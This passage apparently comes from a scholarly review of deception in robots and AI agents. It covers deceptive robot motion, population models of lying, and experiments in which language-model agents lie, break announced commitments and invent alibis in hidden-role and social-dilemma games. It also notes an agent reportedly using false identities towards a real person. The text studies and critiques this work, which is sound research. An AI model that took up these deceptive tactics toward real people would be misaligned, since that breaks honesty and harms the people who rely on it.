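The short game probably contributed to that result. The mixed strategy used deceptive motion in four of the six rounds, so anyone who always trusted the robot would have been wrong two thirds of the time. But participants mostly kept trusting it. Dragan and colleagues expect the advantage to disappear over many more rounds, as people's guesses approach chance. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) studies the same problem in path planning, where observers had usually been unable to learn.

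### When a robot should deceive

None of these planners decides whether to deceive. Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, proposed two conditions for when a robot should. What the robot gets must depend strongly on what the other agent does, and their interests must conflict. Both conditions hold for the guard robot when a thief is looking for the supplies. The second doesn't hold when a colleague is looking for them, and the first doesn't hold when the supplies are in a vault that the thief can't open.

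Wagner and Arkin measure both conditions from a table of payoffs for each combination of actions, and the robot compares the results with thresholds that its programmer sets. In their examples, direct competition and the prisoner's dilemma meet the conditions, while cooperation between teammates does not. Of 1,000 randomly generated situations, 19.1 per cent met them, and simulated robots that deceived in those cases received significantly higher payoffs on average. But Wagner and Arkin assumed that the deception would succeed either always or 80 per cent of the time, so the simulation measured the benefit of successful deception without testing whether a robot could achieve it.

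A separate algorithm chooses the deceptive act. Suppose the supplies are in the West, and finding them is worth 10 to the searcher while failing to find them is worth −10. The robot subtracts 20 from the value of searching West and adds 20 to the value of searching East. The results, −10 for West and 10 for East, are the target for what the searcher should believe. The robot then predicts how each possible false signal would change the searcher's view of the payoffs, and picks the one that comes closest to this target.

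The robot makes the prediction using a network of probabilities that links a hiding place to the evidence it would produce. In Wagner and Arkin's hide-and-seek example, a hidden robot leaves heat, sound and tracks. If all three point to the right-hand corridor, the network gives a 93 per cent probability that the hider is there.

The hider also needs to know what the seeker can perceive, since tracks do not mislead a robot without a camera. In the simulated trials, each seeker had some combination of infrared, sound and vision sensors, or none. The hider could ask the seeker up to three questions about its sensors, and the seeker answered honestly. Deception succeeded in 78 per cent of trials when the hider asked no questions and in 95 per cent when it asked three.

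Most of this improvement follows from the set-up. Suppose a seeker always follows a signal it can sense, and otherwise picks one of the three corridors at random. A hider that knows nothing about the seeker's sensors chooses a signal the seeker can sense half the time, so it should escape in about 83 per cent of trials. A hider that knows which sensors the seeker has can fail only against a seeker with none, so it should escape in about 96 per cent. The trials illustrate the value of knowing the target's senses, but they leave out seekers that suspect a trick.

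Wagner and Arkin then used two small wheeled robots, a hider and a seeker. The hider first learned which coloured markers it tended to knock over on its way to each of three hiding places. The seeker learned these patterns from its own drives. To deceive the seeker, the hider drove towards one place, knocked over the markers on the way, and then went to another.

The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials. A seeker that ignored the markers and guessed would do that badly or worse about 30 per cent of the time, so the total alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that the seeker went to the wrong place in all 13 trials where the hider produced the signal it intended. The hider knocked over the wrong markers in the other seven trials, which included all five failures.

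### Squirrels and false patrols

A robot can mislead without predicting anyone's beliefs. Tree squirrels check their food stores, but if a competitor is nearby they visit empty stores as well. Shim and Arkin (2012), in *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot*, turned this behaviour into rules for a simulated robot.

When it is alone, the robot patrols its real stores. It moves from store $i$ to store $j$ with probability

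$$P_{ij} = \frac{\text{items}_j}{\sum_{k\neq i}\text{items}_k}$$

so it visits the fullest stores most often. It also stays longer where there is more food. A competitor wanders around, watches where the robot lingers, and raids a place if the robot stays there long enough. As soon as the robot detects the competitor, it starts visiting empty places instead.

Shim and Arkin ran the simulation 30 times with false patrols and 30 times without, and measured how long the competitor took to find and raid a real store. Masters and Sardina report that the deceptive robots kept their food significantly longer. The competitor never learned that patrols could be false, which must have helped the deceptive robots.

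The guard robot could follow the same rules by driving to East whenever it sees a searcher. Like the robot guard that learned to roll towards East, it would not be deceiving by Sarkadi's definition, but it would be by Wagner and Arkin's. They follow biologists in viewing deception as false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, whether or not the communicator intends it.

### How people react to a deceptive robot

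A person who notices the deception has to decide whether the robot meant it. In 2015 Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab the bottle that a robot arm was reaching for. The arm moved directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Seven people thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, two attributed the movement to a programmer and three thought the arm had to move that way.

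Afterwards the players rated the robot as a better opponent but trusted it less. They also found it more engaging, though this change was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several ratings. One player who thought the deception was deliberate kept trusting the robot because it had not broken the rules, while others said they trusted it less despite this.

In an earlier experiment, the robot did break the rules. In 2010 Short, Hart and colleagues had people play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot built to resemble an infant. As Hart recalls in *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, Nico played fairly with some people and cheated others, either by announcing the wrong result or by changing its hand gesture after seeing theirs. The people it cheated found the game less fair, but they were more engaged and attributed more of a mind to the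 robot.

This experiment measures how people react to cheating they can see. It is often cited as a study of deception, but a player who sees the robot change its gesture need not believe anything false. According to Dragan and colleagues, people in studies of this kind tend to attribute deception to error unless it is very obvious. A robot that deceives subtly may therefore keep more trust than one that cheats openly, at least until people work out what it is doing.

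More recent work studies deception that the target may enjoy. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) describes a robot that imitates the street vendors who offer a customer an ice cream and keep pulling it away. A large user study found both positive and negative effects on people's experience, and the researchers advise using such tricks only in suitable settings.

Robots can also deceive people for their own good, as Castelfranchi predicted. Shim's dissertation, *The benefits of other-oriented robot deception in human-robot interaction*, develops robots that do this. Wagner and Arkin suggest that a rescue robot might deceive a panicking victim to calm them. But their own test for deception requires a conflict of interests, so this case would fail it when the robot and the victim both want a safe rescue.

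### What a robot's appearance suggests

People form beliefs about what a robot can do from its body as well as its movements. Some participants in the robot-arm study expected the arm to work like a human one. One said of the bottle the arm seemed to be reaching for, "If it were me, that's the one I would be going for". A few guessed the right bottle from the beginning, but only because they were wrong about how the arm could swing.

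A robot's appearance can suggest an ability it lacks or conceal one it has. Suppose the guard robot has large decorative glass eyes on the front and a camera on the back. A searcher creeps up from behind, thinking the robot can't see them, and is caught. The robot has done nothing to cause this mistake, and it may have no model of the searcher.

Sorell and Draper hold that deception requires an intention to create false beliefs. If a designer added the glass eyes only to make the robot look friendly, the searcher would be mistaken but not deceived. The reasoning that Sharkey and Sharkey apply to robots that seem to care would make the eyes deceptive whatever the designer intended.

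The argument for defining deception without intention is that the harm can be the same either way. Someone who relies on a robot because it seems to care is no better off if its makers never meant to give that impression. Requiring intention could also reward manufacturers for not finding out what their customers believe. But if every false belief about a robot counted as deception, its makers would be deceiving even a customer who ignored a clear label showing where the camera was.

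Artiga and Paternotte's account of function suggests a position between these two. Eyes that exist to look friendly mislead the searcher only as a side effect. If the manufacturer discovers that they help catch thieves and keeps them on the next model for that reason, misleading people becomes part of their function. The new model is then deceptive, although it looks the same as the old one.

*A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (Shim and Arkin, 2013) does not separate these cases. Dragan and colleagues describe its taxonomy as linking physical deception with a lack of intention and behavioural deception with intention. But a designer can add false eyes on purpose, and the players in the bottle game disagreed about whether a deceptive movement was intentional.

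### An observer with only one question

The robots in this strand mostly model an observer trying to work out one thing, such as which depot the robot is heading for. Masters and Sardina state that their observer does not expect deception. Wagner and Arkin point out that a seeker might know the tracks are fake, and that the hider might know that the seeker knows, but they do not model either possibility.

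Suspecting even a little deception can change what the searcher concludes. Suppose both depots are equally likely, and half of all robots drive directly to their depot while the other half always head towards the wrong one first. A first step to the right is then equally likely to come from a direct robot bound for East or a feigning robot bound for West. The searcher should still consider both depots equally likely, although Dragan and colleagues' formula, with a cost of 1 per step, gives East a probability of 88 per cent.

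The searcher may also know things that the route does not show, such as that East's gate is rusted shut. Dragan and colleagues' formula could represent this by giving East a low probability from the start, but the robot would first have to find out what the searcher had seen. The deceiver in Sarkadi and colleagues' dialogue model records such beliefs but has no body. In experiments where vision-language models control simulated bodies, agents can combine movement with talk, though without an explicit model of the observer like the ones used here.

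## Population models: how deception spreads in a society of agents

Most of the models so far involve one deceiver and one target. Population models track many agents through many encounters to see whether deception spreads or dies out. They represent little of what goes on inside each agent, and some reduce an agent to a strategy and a payoff.

### Information as a public good

Suppose five scouts pool what they know about the depots. Each can spend one unit of effort on a useful report. The reports are worth three times the effort spent on them, and all five scouts share that value equally. If everyone contributes, each scout gets 3, a net gain of 2 after effort. If one scout contributes nothing, the other four reports are worth 12, so each scout gets 2.4. The idle scout keeps all of that, while the others gain only 1.4 after effort. Each scout does better by not contributing, whatever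 the others do, but they all get nothing if nobody contributes. Economists call this a public goods game.

In evolutionary versions of the game, agents compare payoffs, copy strategies that do better than their own, and occasionally switch at random. These models don't assume that anyone works out which strategy is best. A strategy can spread because it has a higher payoff than its rivals, even if everyone ends up with a lower payoff than before.

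*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) uses such a game to study deception in knowledge sharing. Its population has 100 agents, who all start as defectors and play in groups of five. The model includes strategies from earlier public goods games and adds deceivers and agents that look for deceivers.

| Strategy | Contributes? | Other costs and rewards |
|---|---|---|
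| Cooperator | Yes | Pays a small tax that rewards punishers and interrogators |
| Defector | No | Pays fines to punishers |
| Loner | Stays out of the game | Always gets 0.3 |
| Peer-punisher | Yes | Pays for each defector it punishes |
| Pool-punisher | Yes | Pays a fixed 0.7 in advance, even if there is nobody to punish |
| Deceiver | No | Escapes the punishers but pays a cost for deceiving |
| Interrogator | Yes | Pays to question cooperators and deceivers, and to punish deceivers |
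| Hybrid interrogator | Yes | Does the work of an interrogator and of one type of punisher, and pays for both |

### What deceiving costs

A deceiver is like a scout who hands in a worthless report and passes for a contributor. The cost of doing this is

$$c_{\text{Dec}} = n(1-t)(1-k) + n_{\text{Int}}(1-k)\,\Gamma$$

The first part is cognitive load, which depends on the number of agents the deceiver has to convince, $n$, the deceiver's communicative skill, $k$, and the level of trust in the population, $t$. Other deceivers count towards $n$ because they look like contributors too. The second part is leakage, which rises with the number of interrogators, $n_{\text{Int}}$, and the penalty for deception, $\Gamma$. In the main simulations $k$ is 0.5 and $\Gamma$ is 0.8. The model then multiplies the total by 4/99, because a player meets four of the other 99 agents in each game. By counting cognitive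 load against the deceiver, Sarkadi and colleagues side with Interpersonal Deception Theory against the view that lying takes no extra effort.

They define trust as

$$t = \frac{N - n_D}{N}$$

where $N$ is the size of the population and $n_D$ is the number of defectors. Deceivers do not count towards $n_D$, so only open defectors lower trust. Loners don't lower it either, although they contribute nothing.

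Suppose the population has 60 cooperators, 20 deceivers and 20 defectors. Trust is 0.8, and each deceiver loses $80 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 4/99$, or about 0.32. If the 20 defectors also became deceivers, trust would rise to 1 and deceivers would lose nothing by lying. Only scouts who openly refuse to report therefore lower trust and make lying harder for everyone. Sarkadi and colleagues cite Truth-Default Theory to support the trust term, but in the simulation catching a deceiver doesn't make anyone more suspicious.

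### When contributors survive

Sarkadi and colleagues ran six versions of the game, each 1,000 times at two strengths of imitation. Agents always copy the better strategy when the strength is infinite, but may not copy one with only a slightly higher payoff when it is 1,000, which the researchers call weak or intermediate. The table shows average shares of the population, with all contributors counted together.

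| Who does the policing | Contributors | Defectors | Deceivers | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types of punisher; no deceivers in the game | 99.8% | 0.1% | – | 0.1% |
| Both types of punisher | 19% | 32% | 30% | 19% |
| Pool-punishers and interrogators | 19% | 38% | 22% | 22% |
| Peer-punishers and interrogators | 20% | 34% | 26% | 20% |
| Pool-hybrid interrogators | 14% | 34% | 26% | 26% |
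| Peer-hybrid interrogators | 28% | 30% | 20% | 23% |
| Peer-hybrid interrogators, infinite imitation | 77% | 10% | 6% | 7% |

All rows except the last show results for the lower imitation strength. In the first five versions, making imitation infinitely strong changed the shares by less than one percentage point.

Without deceivers, nearly the whole population became peer-punishers. Once they have driven out the defectors, they have nobody to punish, so policing doesn't reduce their payoff. When Sarkadi and colleagues added deceivers, the share of peer-punishers fell to 13 per cent. It fell because the formulas give every participant the same payout, so a free-rider comes out ahead by the full contribution of 1. A lone deceiver among peer-punishers is also fully trusted and meets no interrogators, so deceiving doesn't reduce its payoff. Deceivers spread until hardly anyone contributes. Loners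 then earn more than anyone else, and the cycle can start again.

Defectors outnumbered deceivers in every version. Deception seems to do much of its damage by removing the punishers who had limited open free-riding.

Separate interrogators did little to help, because interrogating uses up too much of their payoff. If one defector in the population of 60 cooperators, 20 deceivers and 20 defectors becomes an interrogator, it gets about 1.8 from the pool and loses about the same amount by questioning and punishing. Once its own contribution is subtracted and its income from the tax is added, it has about 0.2 left, less than a loner gets. A few interrogators also don't deter anyone. If there are no defectors, a deceiver still earns more than a cooperator until about 63 of the 100 agents are interrogators, and in the simulations interrogators averaged 3 to 5 per cent of the population.

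Sarkadi and colleagues had predicted that each of the four arrangements with interrogators would restore cooperation at both strengths of imitation. Only one of these eight predictions came true, for peer-hybrid interrogators under infinite imitation. Even there the outcome varied a lot between runs. The hybrids' share averaged 74 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

The payoffs suggest why this version depends so much on imitation. Suppose one cooperator appears among 99 peer-hybrid interrogators. The cooperator pays a tax of 0.02, and each interrogator pays 0.02 to question it but gets back a small share of the tax. This puts the interrogators ahead by about 0.0002. Agents who always copy the better strategy will eliminate the cooperator, while agents who sometimes ignore so small a difference may not. With two cooperators, questioning costs twice as much, so cooperators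 earn more than interrogators and can replace them, which leaves the population open to deceivers. The tax and the cost of questioning a single cooperator are this close only because Sarkadi and colleagues set both the tax and the price of questioning an agent at 0.5.

Raising the penalty for deception always reduced the number of deceivers, but it increased contributions only where the interrogators were hybrids. With pool-hybrids, contributions rose only when the penalty exceeded 800, a thousand times its usual value. When the deceivers' skill approached its maximum, deceivers won even against peer-hybrids, because both parts of the cost formula shrink to zero as $k$ approaches 1.

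Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that decentralised, case-by-case policing can protect shared knowledge. One of their examples is the online drug market Silk Road, where members could check sellers' records and earn rewards for exposing bad sellers. The simulation supports their conclusion only for agents that always copy the better strategy.

### Deception without beliefs

These formulas have no term for a statement, a target or a belief. A deceiver is a free-rider whom different agents fine by different amounts, and the results would be the same if "deceiver" were relabelled as another kind of concealed free-rider. A 2014 model by Abdallah and colleagues used the same basic game to study corruption, and Sarkadi and colleagues note that its conclusions were similar. A false report also does no more harm in this game than no report, although a misled searcher does worse than an ignorant one.

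Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2019), in *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations*, kept more of the exchange between speaker and hearer. In their sender–receiver game, the shares of liars and believers in the population can both change. They distinguish four types of lie by whom they help and harm. A black lie helps the sender and harms the receiver, an altruistic white lie helps the receiver and harms the sender, a Pareto white lie helps both, and a spiteful lie harms both. The public goods game includes only deception that benefits the deceiver.

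*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) presents an Evolutionary Deception Game in which deceivers and investigators can reason about other minds at different levels. Investigators came to dominate only when they reasoned one level deeper than deceivers. This produced a cycle in which each side gained by reasoning further than the other, though deeper reasoning affected the two sides differently. Population size and the strength of social learning also influenced which strategies dominated.

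The guard in the depot example had to guess how deeply a particular searcher reasoned. Agents in a population don't need to guess this, because imitation can spread whichever depth of reasoning is currently most successful. The study therefore gives one possible reason why a society would develop deeper theory of mind, which models of a single conversation assume.

Sarkadi (2024) extended this research with evolutionary simulations of how self-governing societies of people and machines respond to deception, including large-scale attacks, when their members have a limited ability to adapt. In *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, Sarkadi and Lewis (2024) modelled the evolution of lies, bullshit and deception separately, whereas the 2021 game has a single strategy for all three. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) studies a related question with language-model agents in a sustainability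 game.

### Lies between neighbours

In the public goods game anyone can meet anyone, but people mostly deal with those they know. Iñiguez, Govezensky and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Deception in Social Networks*, simulated a network in which lies can strengthen or break the links between agents. Each agent has a private opinion between −1 and 1, and a public opinion that others perceive. Agents tell the truth to a neighbour if the two have another neighbour in common. What agent $j$ tells any other neighbour, $i$, is

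$$w = q\,x_j \pm (1-q)\,y_i$$

where $x_j$ is the speaker's private opinion, $y_i$ is the listener's public opinion and $q$ is the honesty of the society, from 0 to 1. With the plus sign this is a white lie, which moves the message towards what the listener seems to think. With the minus sign it is an antisocial lie, which moves the message away from it.

In a half-honest society, where $q$ is 0.5, white lies produced two large communities with weak links between them. When honesty fell to zero, these communities broke up into small groups of honest agents, still connected by dishonest agents. Antisocial lies did more damage, leaving small, weakly connected communities in the half-honest society and almost every agent isolated at zero honesty.

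Honest agents formed tight groups in the network, moderately deceptive ones became bridges between groups, and the most dishonest ended up on the margins. Antisocial lies increased the number of undecided agents, while white lies slightly reduced it. Iñiguez and colleagues suggest that a society may work best with an intermediate amount of deception.

Much of the benefit of white lies comes from the model's rule for how links between agents strengthen or weaken. If two agents firmly agree both in private and in public, their link grows at a rate of 3. If they disagree in private but seem to agree in public, it grows at a rate of 2. If they disagree both in private and in public, it weakens and eventually breaks. Because apparent agreement strengthens links, pretending to agree holds the network together. In a society where people resented flattery, white lies might weaken the network instead.

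The term "antisocial lie" is also misleading here. Suppose two guards are discussing whether to move the supplies to East, and the first is privately against it, at −1, while the second is publicly in favour, at 1. If honesty is zero and the first guard is an antisocial liar, he says −1, which is what he thinks. The network breaks up because agents contradict each other, whether or not what they say is false. The liar also gains nothing, although Iñiguez and colleagues introduce antisocial lies as lies for personal gain.

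The earlier model keeps honesty fixed to isolate its effect on the network, so its agents cannot learn to lie more or less. The follow-up, *Dynamics of deceptive interactions in social networks* (2015), proposes a more realistic model and starts from the question of why people lie.

*Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* describes a simulated society of three ranked castes, numbered 0 to 2, with different rates of deception. When the researchers ran the simulation with only one caste at a time, the rates for castes 1 and 2 became almost identical. The rate for caste 0 fell more slowly, because its members punished deception less. The differences between castes seem to depend partly on whom their members interact with.

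### Gossip about who is honest

In the reputation game of Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2021), in *Theoretical Modeling of Communication Dynamics*, each agent has its own view of how honest every agent is, including itself, whereas the trust term in the public goods game is a single number for the whole population. An agent calculates a speaker's expected honesty from roughly how many honest and dishonest statements it thinks the speaker has made, using the same formula as the trust score $\tau$ in Trpin and colleagues' coin game. It also tracks how uncertain this estimate is. Three honest statements and one dishonest one give an expected honesty of 0.67, as do 39 honest statements and 19 dishonest ones, but the second estimate is much more certain.

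Agents talk in pairs, always about someone's honesty. Each has a fixed probability of speaking honestly. When they lie, they promote agents who speak well of them and disparage those who don't, so they keep lists of friends and enemies. Listeners catch lies mainly by noticing a "blush", which most liars show 10 per cent of the time, or a message that differs too much from what they already believe. A clever liar therefore estimates the listener's opinion and sends it back slightly altered, which takes a simple theory of mind.

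Enßlin and colleagues found that manipulative, dominant and destructive strategies significantly increased an agent's reputation, to the detriment of others. The simulations also produced cliques, echo chambers, groups whose opinions froze, and agents who deceived themselves. The public goods game cannot produce any of these outcomes because its agents have no opinions about one another.

The reputation game represents more of what happens between speaker and listener than the other population models do, but its agents talk only about honesty. A guard can call himself honest or call another guard a liar, but can't say that the supplies are in East. Listeners also judge a message partly by how well it fits their own beliefs, so an honest agent with an unpopular view can look like a liar.

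Agents can also care about seeming knowledgeable. Caminada links much bullshit to this motive, and Staab and Caminada have studied bullshitting agents that keep up an appearance of competence. Suppose a population rewards scouts for every report that proves right and ignores wrong ones. A scout who has no idea where the supplies are should always guess a depot, because a guess earns a reward half the time and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Punishing only known lies would not stop this, since the scout never says anything they believe to be false.

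### People and machines in the same group

Agents in these simulations respond to payoffs, behaviour or messages, regardless of whether their partner is a person or a machine. Experiments suggest that people do care about the difference. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The partner was a person or a bot, and the researchers told participants, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing a bot.

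The researchers had hoped people would get over their distrust as they saw how the bot played. Talal Rahwan, one of the team, told Scientific American that whatever the algorithm did, "people just stuck to their prejudice." A model in which trust depends only on past behaviour would miss this effect.

Sarkadi summarises the experiment as showing that people cooperate more with deceptive machines than with friendly ones. That is misleading, because the experiment compared bots that participants thought were people with bots they knew to be bots. The experimenters supplied the false information, and the bot did not have to intend to deceive anyone, so by Sarkadi's own definition the experimenters were the deceivers.

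More recent work with language models supports the same conclusion. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports on experiments in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that an AI was making decisions for their partner. When they were unsure, they behaved normally, and they often secretly used AI themselves. A rule requiring machines to identify themselves could therefore prevent one kind of deception but also make people somewhat less cooperative.

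People may also choose to have machines deceive for them. Sarkadi cites a 2018 study by Mell and colleagues, which found that people with more negotiating experience were more likely to endorse deception by an AI agent representing them. Deceptive agents could then spread through a society because their owners prefer them, even if the agents never copy one another.

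## Experiments with language-model agents in games of talk and action

The guard could also be a language-model agent, a program whose decisions and messages come from a large language model. Its programmer would describe the depots in ordinary sentences, instruct it to keep searchers away from the supplies, and prompt it for messages and actions. It might produce the remark about the truck even if no one had written a rule about trucks. But the programmer would have no explicit list of the agent's beliefs and intentions to consult, so it would be harder to establish whether the agent meant the remark to mislead.

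### Why experimenters use hidden-role games

Many of these experiments use party games such as Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us, in which some players have a secret role. In Among Us, a few imposters hide in a larger crew. Crewmates do small tasks around a map while the imposters try to kill them unseen. When someone reports a body, the survivors discuss who did it and vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting every imposter, and the imposters win once the crew no longer outnumbers them.

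*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why such games are popular. Secret roles give players an obvious incentive to deceive, and fixed rules let experimenters observe and score each deceptive act. They can check an alibi, for example, against the record of where everyone was. The games also keep the deception among programs, which is not always the case elsewhere. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used false identities towards a real person.

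The incentive is also a limitation. The game requires an imposter to lie, so these experiments measure how agents deceive when given a reason to, but provide little evidence of how often they would deceive without one.

### Coding what imposters say

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us, a hundred for each of eleven combinations of crew size and number of imposters. Meta's Llama 3.2 played every role.

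They first sorted 34,882 remarks from the meetings by speech act, which is what a speaker does by saying something. "Let's all check Electrical next" is a directive, because the speaker is trying to get others to act. A claim to have seen Red in Storage is a representative, because it commits the speaker to its truth. About 98 per cent of remarks were directives. Representatives made up 1.7 per cent of imposters' remarks and 0.5 per cent of crewmates'.

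Google's Gemini assigned the labels. On a sample of 50 remarks, it agreed with human coders 72 per cent of the time, as often as the humans agreed with each other. But when Milkowski and Weninger ran it three times on the full set, only 40.9 per cent of remarks received the same label each time. This is hard to reconcile with the main result that 98 per cent of remarks were directives. If every run had produced that figure, at least 94 per cent of remarks would have been labelled directives all three times. At least one run must have put at least about a fifth of the remarks in other categories.

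Gemini then sorted the remarks by type of deception, giving the same label in all three runs for 87.2 per cent of them. Equivocation, or vague or noncommittal talk that misleads without being false, accounted for 91.2 per cent. Falsehoods made up 2.2 per cent and concealment 0.7 per cent, and the rest were missing or unclassifiable. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training discourages models from stating falsehoods but leaves them free to be vague.

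The coding scheme may have produced much of this result. It has no category for honest speech, although the researchers also report results for crewmates, who have no role to hide. A suggestion to check Electrical is neither true nor false, so it cannot be coded as a falsehood, and equivocation is the closest remaining label. We therefore cannot infer from the 91.2 per cent figure how often imposters chose to be vague instead of lying.

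No type of deception, including equivocation, predicted the winner. Equivocation made up 93.4 per cent of the coded remarks in winning games and 90.5 per cent in losing ones, but the overall mix of deception types did not differ significantly between them. Equivocation increased with the number of ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings and more talk of every kind, which could explain the increase.

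### Planned lies and changes of plan

An announcement that names a future action is easier to check than a vague remark. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games of ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do. Afterwards it saw everyone's choices and rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5.

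Comparing the plan, the announcement and the action gives four patterns. Suppose the guard has to say which depot he will patrol tonight.

| Private plan | Announcement | Action | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | West | West | Honest |
| West | East | West | Premeditated deception |
| West | West | East | Impulsive change |
| West | East | East | Planned to deceive, but kept his word |

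In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. Each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but they all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7 per cent of the time, and it had nearly always stated the intention in its private plan. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, only 4.5 per cent of its broken announcements were premeditated. An agent that volunteers and then hears others volunteer has a good reason to change its mind.

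How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3 to 96.7 per cent, that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 61.9, and that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 10.2 to 98.6. Shi and colleagues say that the same model ranges from 0 to 98.6 per cent, but the 0 is Claude's and the 98.6 is Llama's.

Shi and colleagues' measure of premeditation has weaknesses. They acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action. Their prompts could also encourage planned lies, because they asked each agent separately what it would do and what it would say, told it to maximise its outcome, and showed it its plan again before it acted. They say that a deviation counts as premeditated only if the action matches the plan, but their formula requires only that the plan differ from the announcement. An agent that plans to contribute five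 tokens, announces three and contributes none would therefore count.

A planned mismatch between announcement and action need not be an attempt to deceive. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents playing each other broke their announcements 98.4 per cent of the time by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. They had no obvious reason to want the others to think they would be selfish. After a few rounds, the others could have learned to read "expensive" as "cheap", as when players in a cheap-talk game swap the meanings of their messages. GPT agents announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, but their trust in each other stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2, so the announcements can have fooled few of them in later rounds.

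Agents did not become more cooperative as they became more honest. When Claude and GPT agents played together, nearly all of them at first promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive meal. Trust rose to about 4, but every agent still earned 2 points a round instead of the 3 they would each have earned if all had ordered the cheap meal.

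Llama did badly in mixed groups. A single Llama agent announcing first among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round while they earned 2.37, and among four Claude agents it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments and the others treat them as cheap talk. But Llama agents also ordered the cheap meal when other Llama agents had announced the expensive one, so Llama may just order the cheap meal whatever the others announce. However, Llama's earnings among GPT agents fell to 0.23 when it announced last, which suggests that the announcements did affect it and supports the researchers' explanation.

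### When word and deed differ

The agents in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* build industry and weapons, attack their neighbours and draw on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, they all lose. In some versions they can declare whom they will attack next, and the researchers tell some of them that they may lie. Agents' actions differed from their declarations even without this permission, and did so more often with it. The increase came mainly from bluffs and diversions, and less from direct betrayals of a neighbour.

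An agent may break a declaration without having meant to when it made it. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has more military units than the target, so it is sensible to call off a declared attack if the target arms itself after hearing the declaration. The increase in broken declarations when agents are allowed to lie is better evidence of intent than the number of broken declarations, because permission to lie gives an agent no obvious reason to change its plans more often. A record of each agent's plan before its declaration, as in Shi and colleagues' games, would help distinguish an intended lie from a later change of plan.

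The researchers also deceived the agents by telling them that using green energy would renew the biosphere, when it only slows the biosphere's loss in the game. An agent that repeated this claim to a neighbour would be making an honest mistake.

### Speech, sight and movement in one game

Ahn and colleagues built MineAmongUs, a version of Among Us inside the three-dimensional game Minecraft, to study speech and movement together. In a text-only game, the guard could not mislead anyone by walking towards East. The players are vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Two imposters play against six crewmates. Crewmates must stand at a station to complete a task, and imposters must wait three minutes between kills. Players can speak only at meetings, up to three times each. If nobody has won after 200 steps, the imposters win.

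An imposter can pretend to work at a station. It can follow a victim, check for witnesses, run from the body, or report the body as if it had just found it. At the next meeting it can invent an alibi or accuse somebody else.

A program called ARIA connects each model to the game by supplying it with information, prompting it for a decision and turning the answer into movement. The information normally includes a list of the other players' last known positions, which updates even when they are behind a wall. When Ahn and colleagues removed this list for the imposters, leaving them only a first-person view and no record of players who had gone out of sight, the imposters killed nobody in ten matches. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini fell from two wins in five matches to none, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B fell from two to one, which it won only because time ran out.

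The imposters rarely had a possible victim in view, and lost track of victims who turned a corner. In the GPT-4.1-mini matches there were no bodies to report, so there were no meetings and no chance to lie. Images still mattered, as GPT-4.1-mini imposters that had the full list but no images averaged 0.2 kills per match and never won. Each condition had only five matches, but the results led the researchers to give both sides the list in all the main experiments, so those agents knew more about where others were than a human player would.

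### Turning play into 23 acts

Two of the researchers separately went through the logs of 48 matches and named every kind of deceptive act they found. One listed 23 kinds and the other 28, and 20 of these matched exactly. They then merged some finer distinctions, dropped one act that only one of them had listed, and settled on 23. A student who had not seen their list coded five matches and arrived at 16 categories. Eight of the 23 acts had exact counterparts among these, eleven overlapped with broader or different categories, and four rare ones had no counterpart.

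Qwen3.6-27B coded the remaining matches. Ahn and colleagues measured its agreement with human coders by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.792 between the two humans and 0.709 between the model and the humans. One passage in the main text calls 0.709 a Spearman correlation, but the appendix gives 0.709 as the kappa and 0.713 as the correlation.

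The model could read private notes attached to the imposters' actions, which made the coding easier. For some actions, ARIA wrote these notes from a template, such as "I am stalking" followed by the victim's name and "to set up a kill". Part of the agreement may therefore come from the model recognising descriptions that the programmers had supplied.

In the first 192 coded matches, about 92 per cent of the deceptive acts in speech were falsifications and about 1 per cent were equivocations, almost the reverse of what Milkowski and Weninger found. Ahn and colleagues suggest that imposters who can act do not need to hedge. The two studies also used different models and defined the categories differently. For example, Ahn and colleagues count a remark that begins "Maybe we should watch Jason closely" as a falsification. It is hedged and mostly a suggestion, so Milkowski and Weninger might well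 have counted it as an equivocation.

### Which acts go with winning

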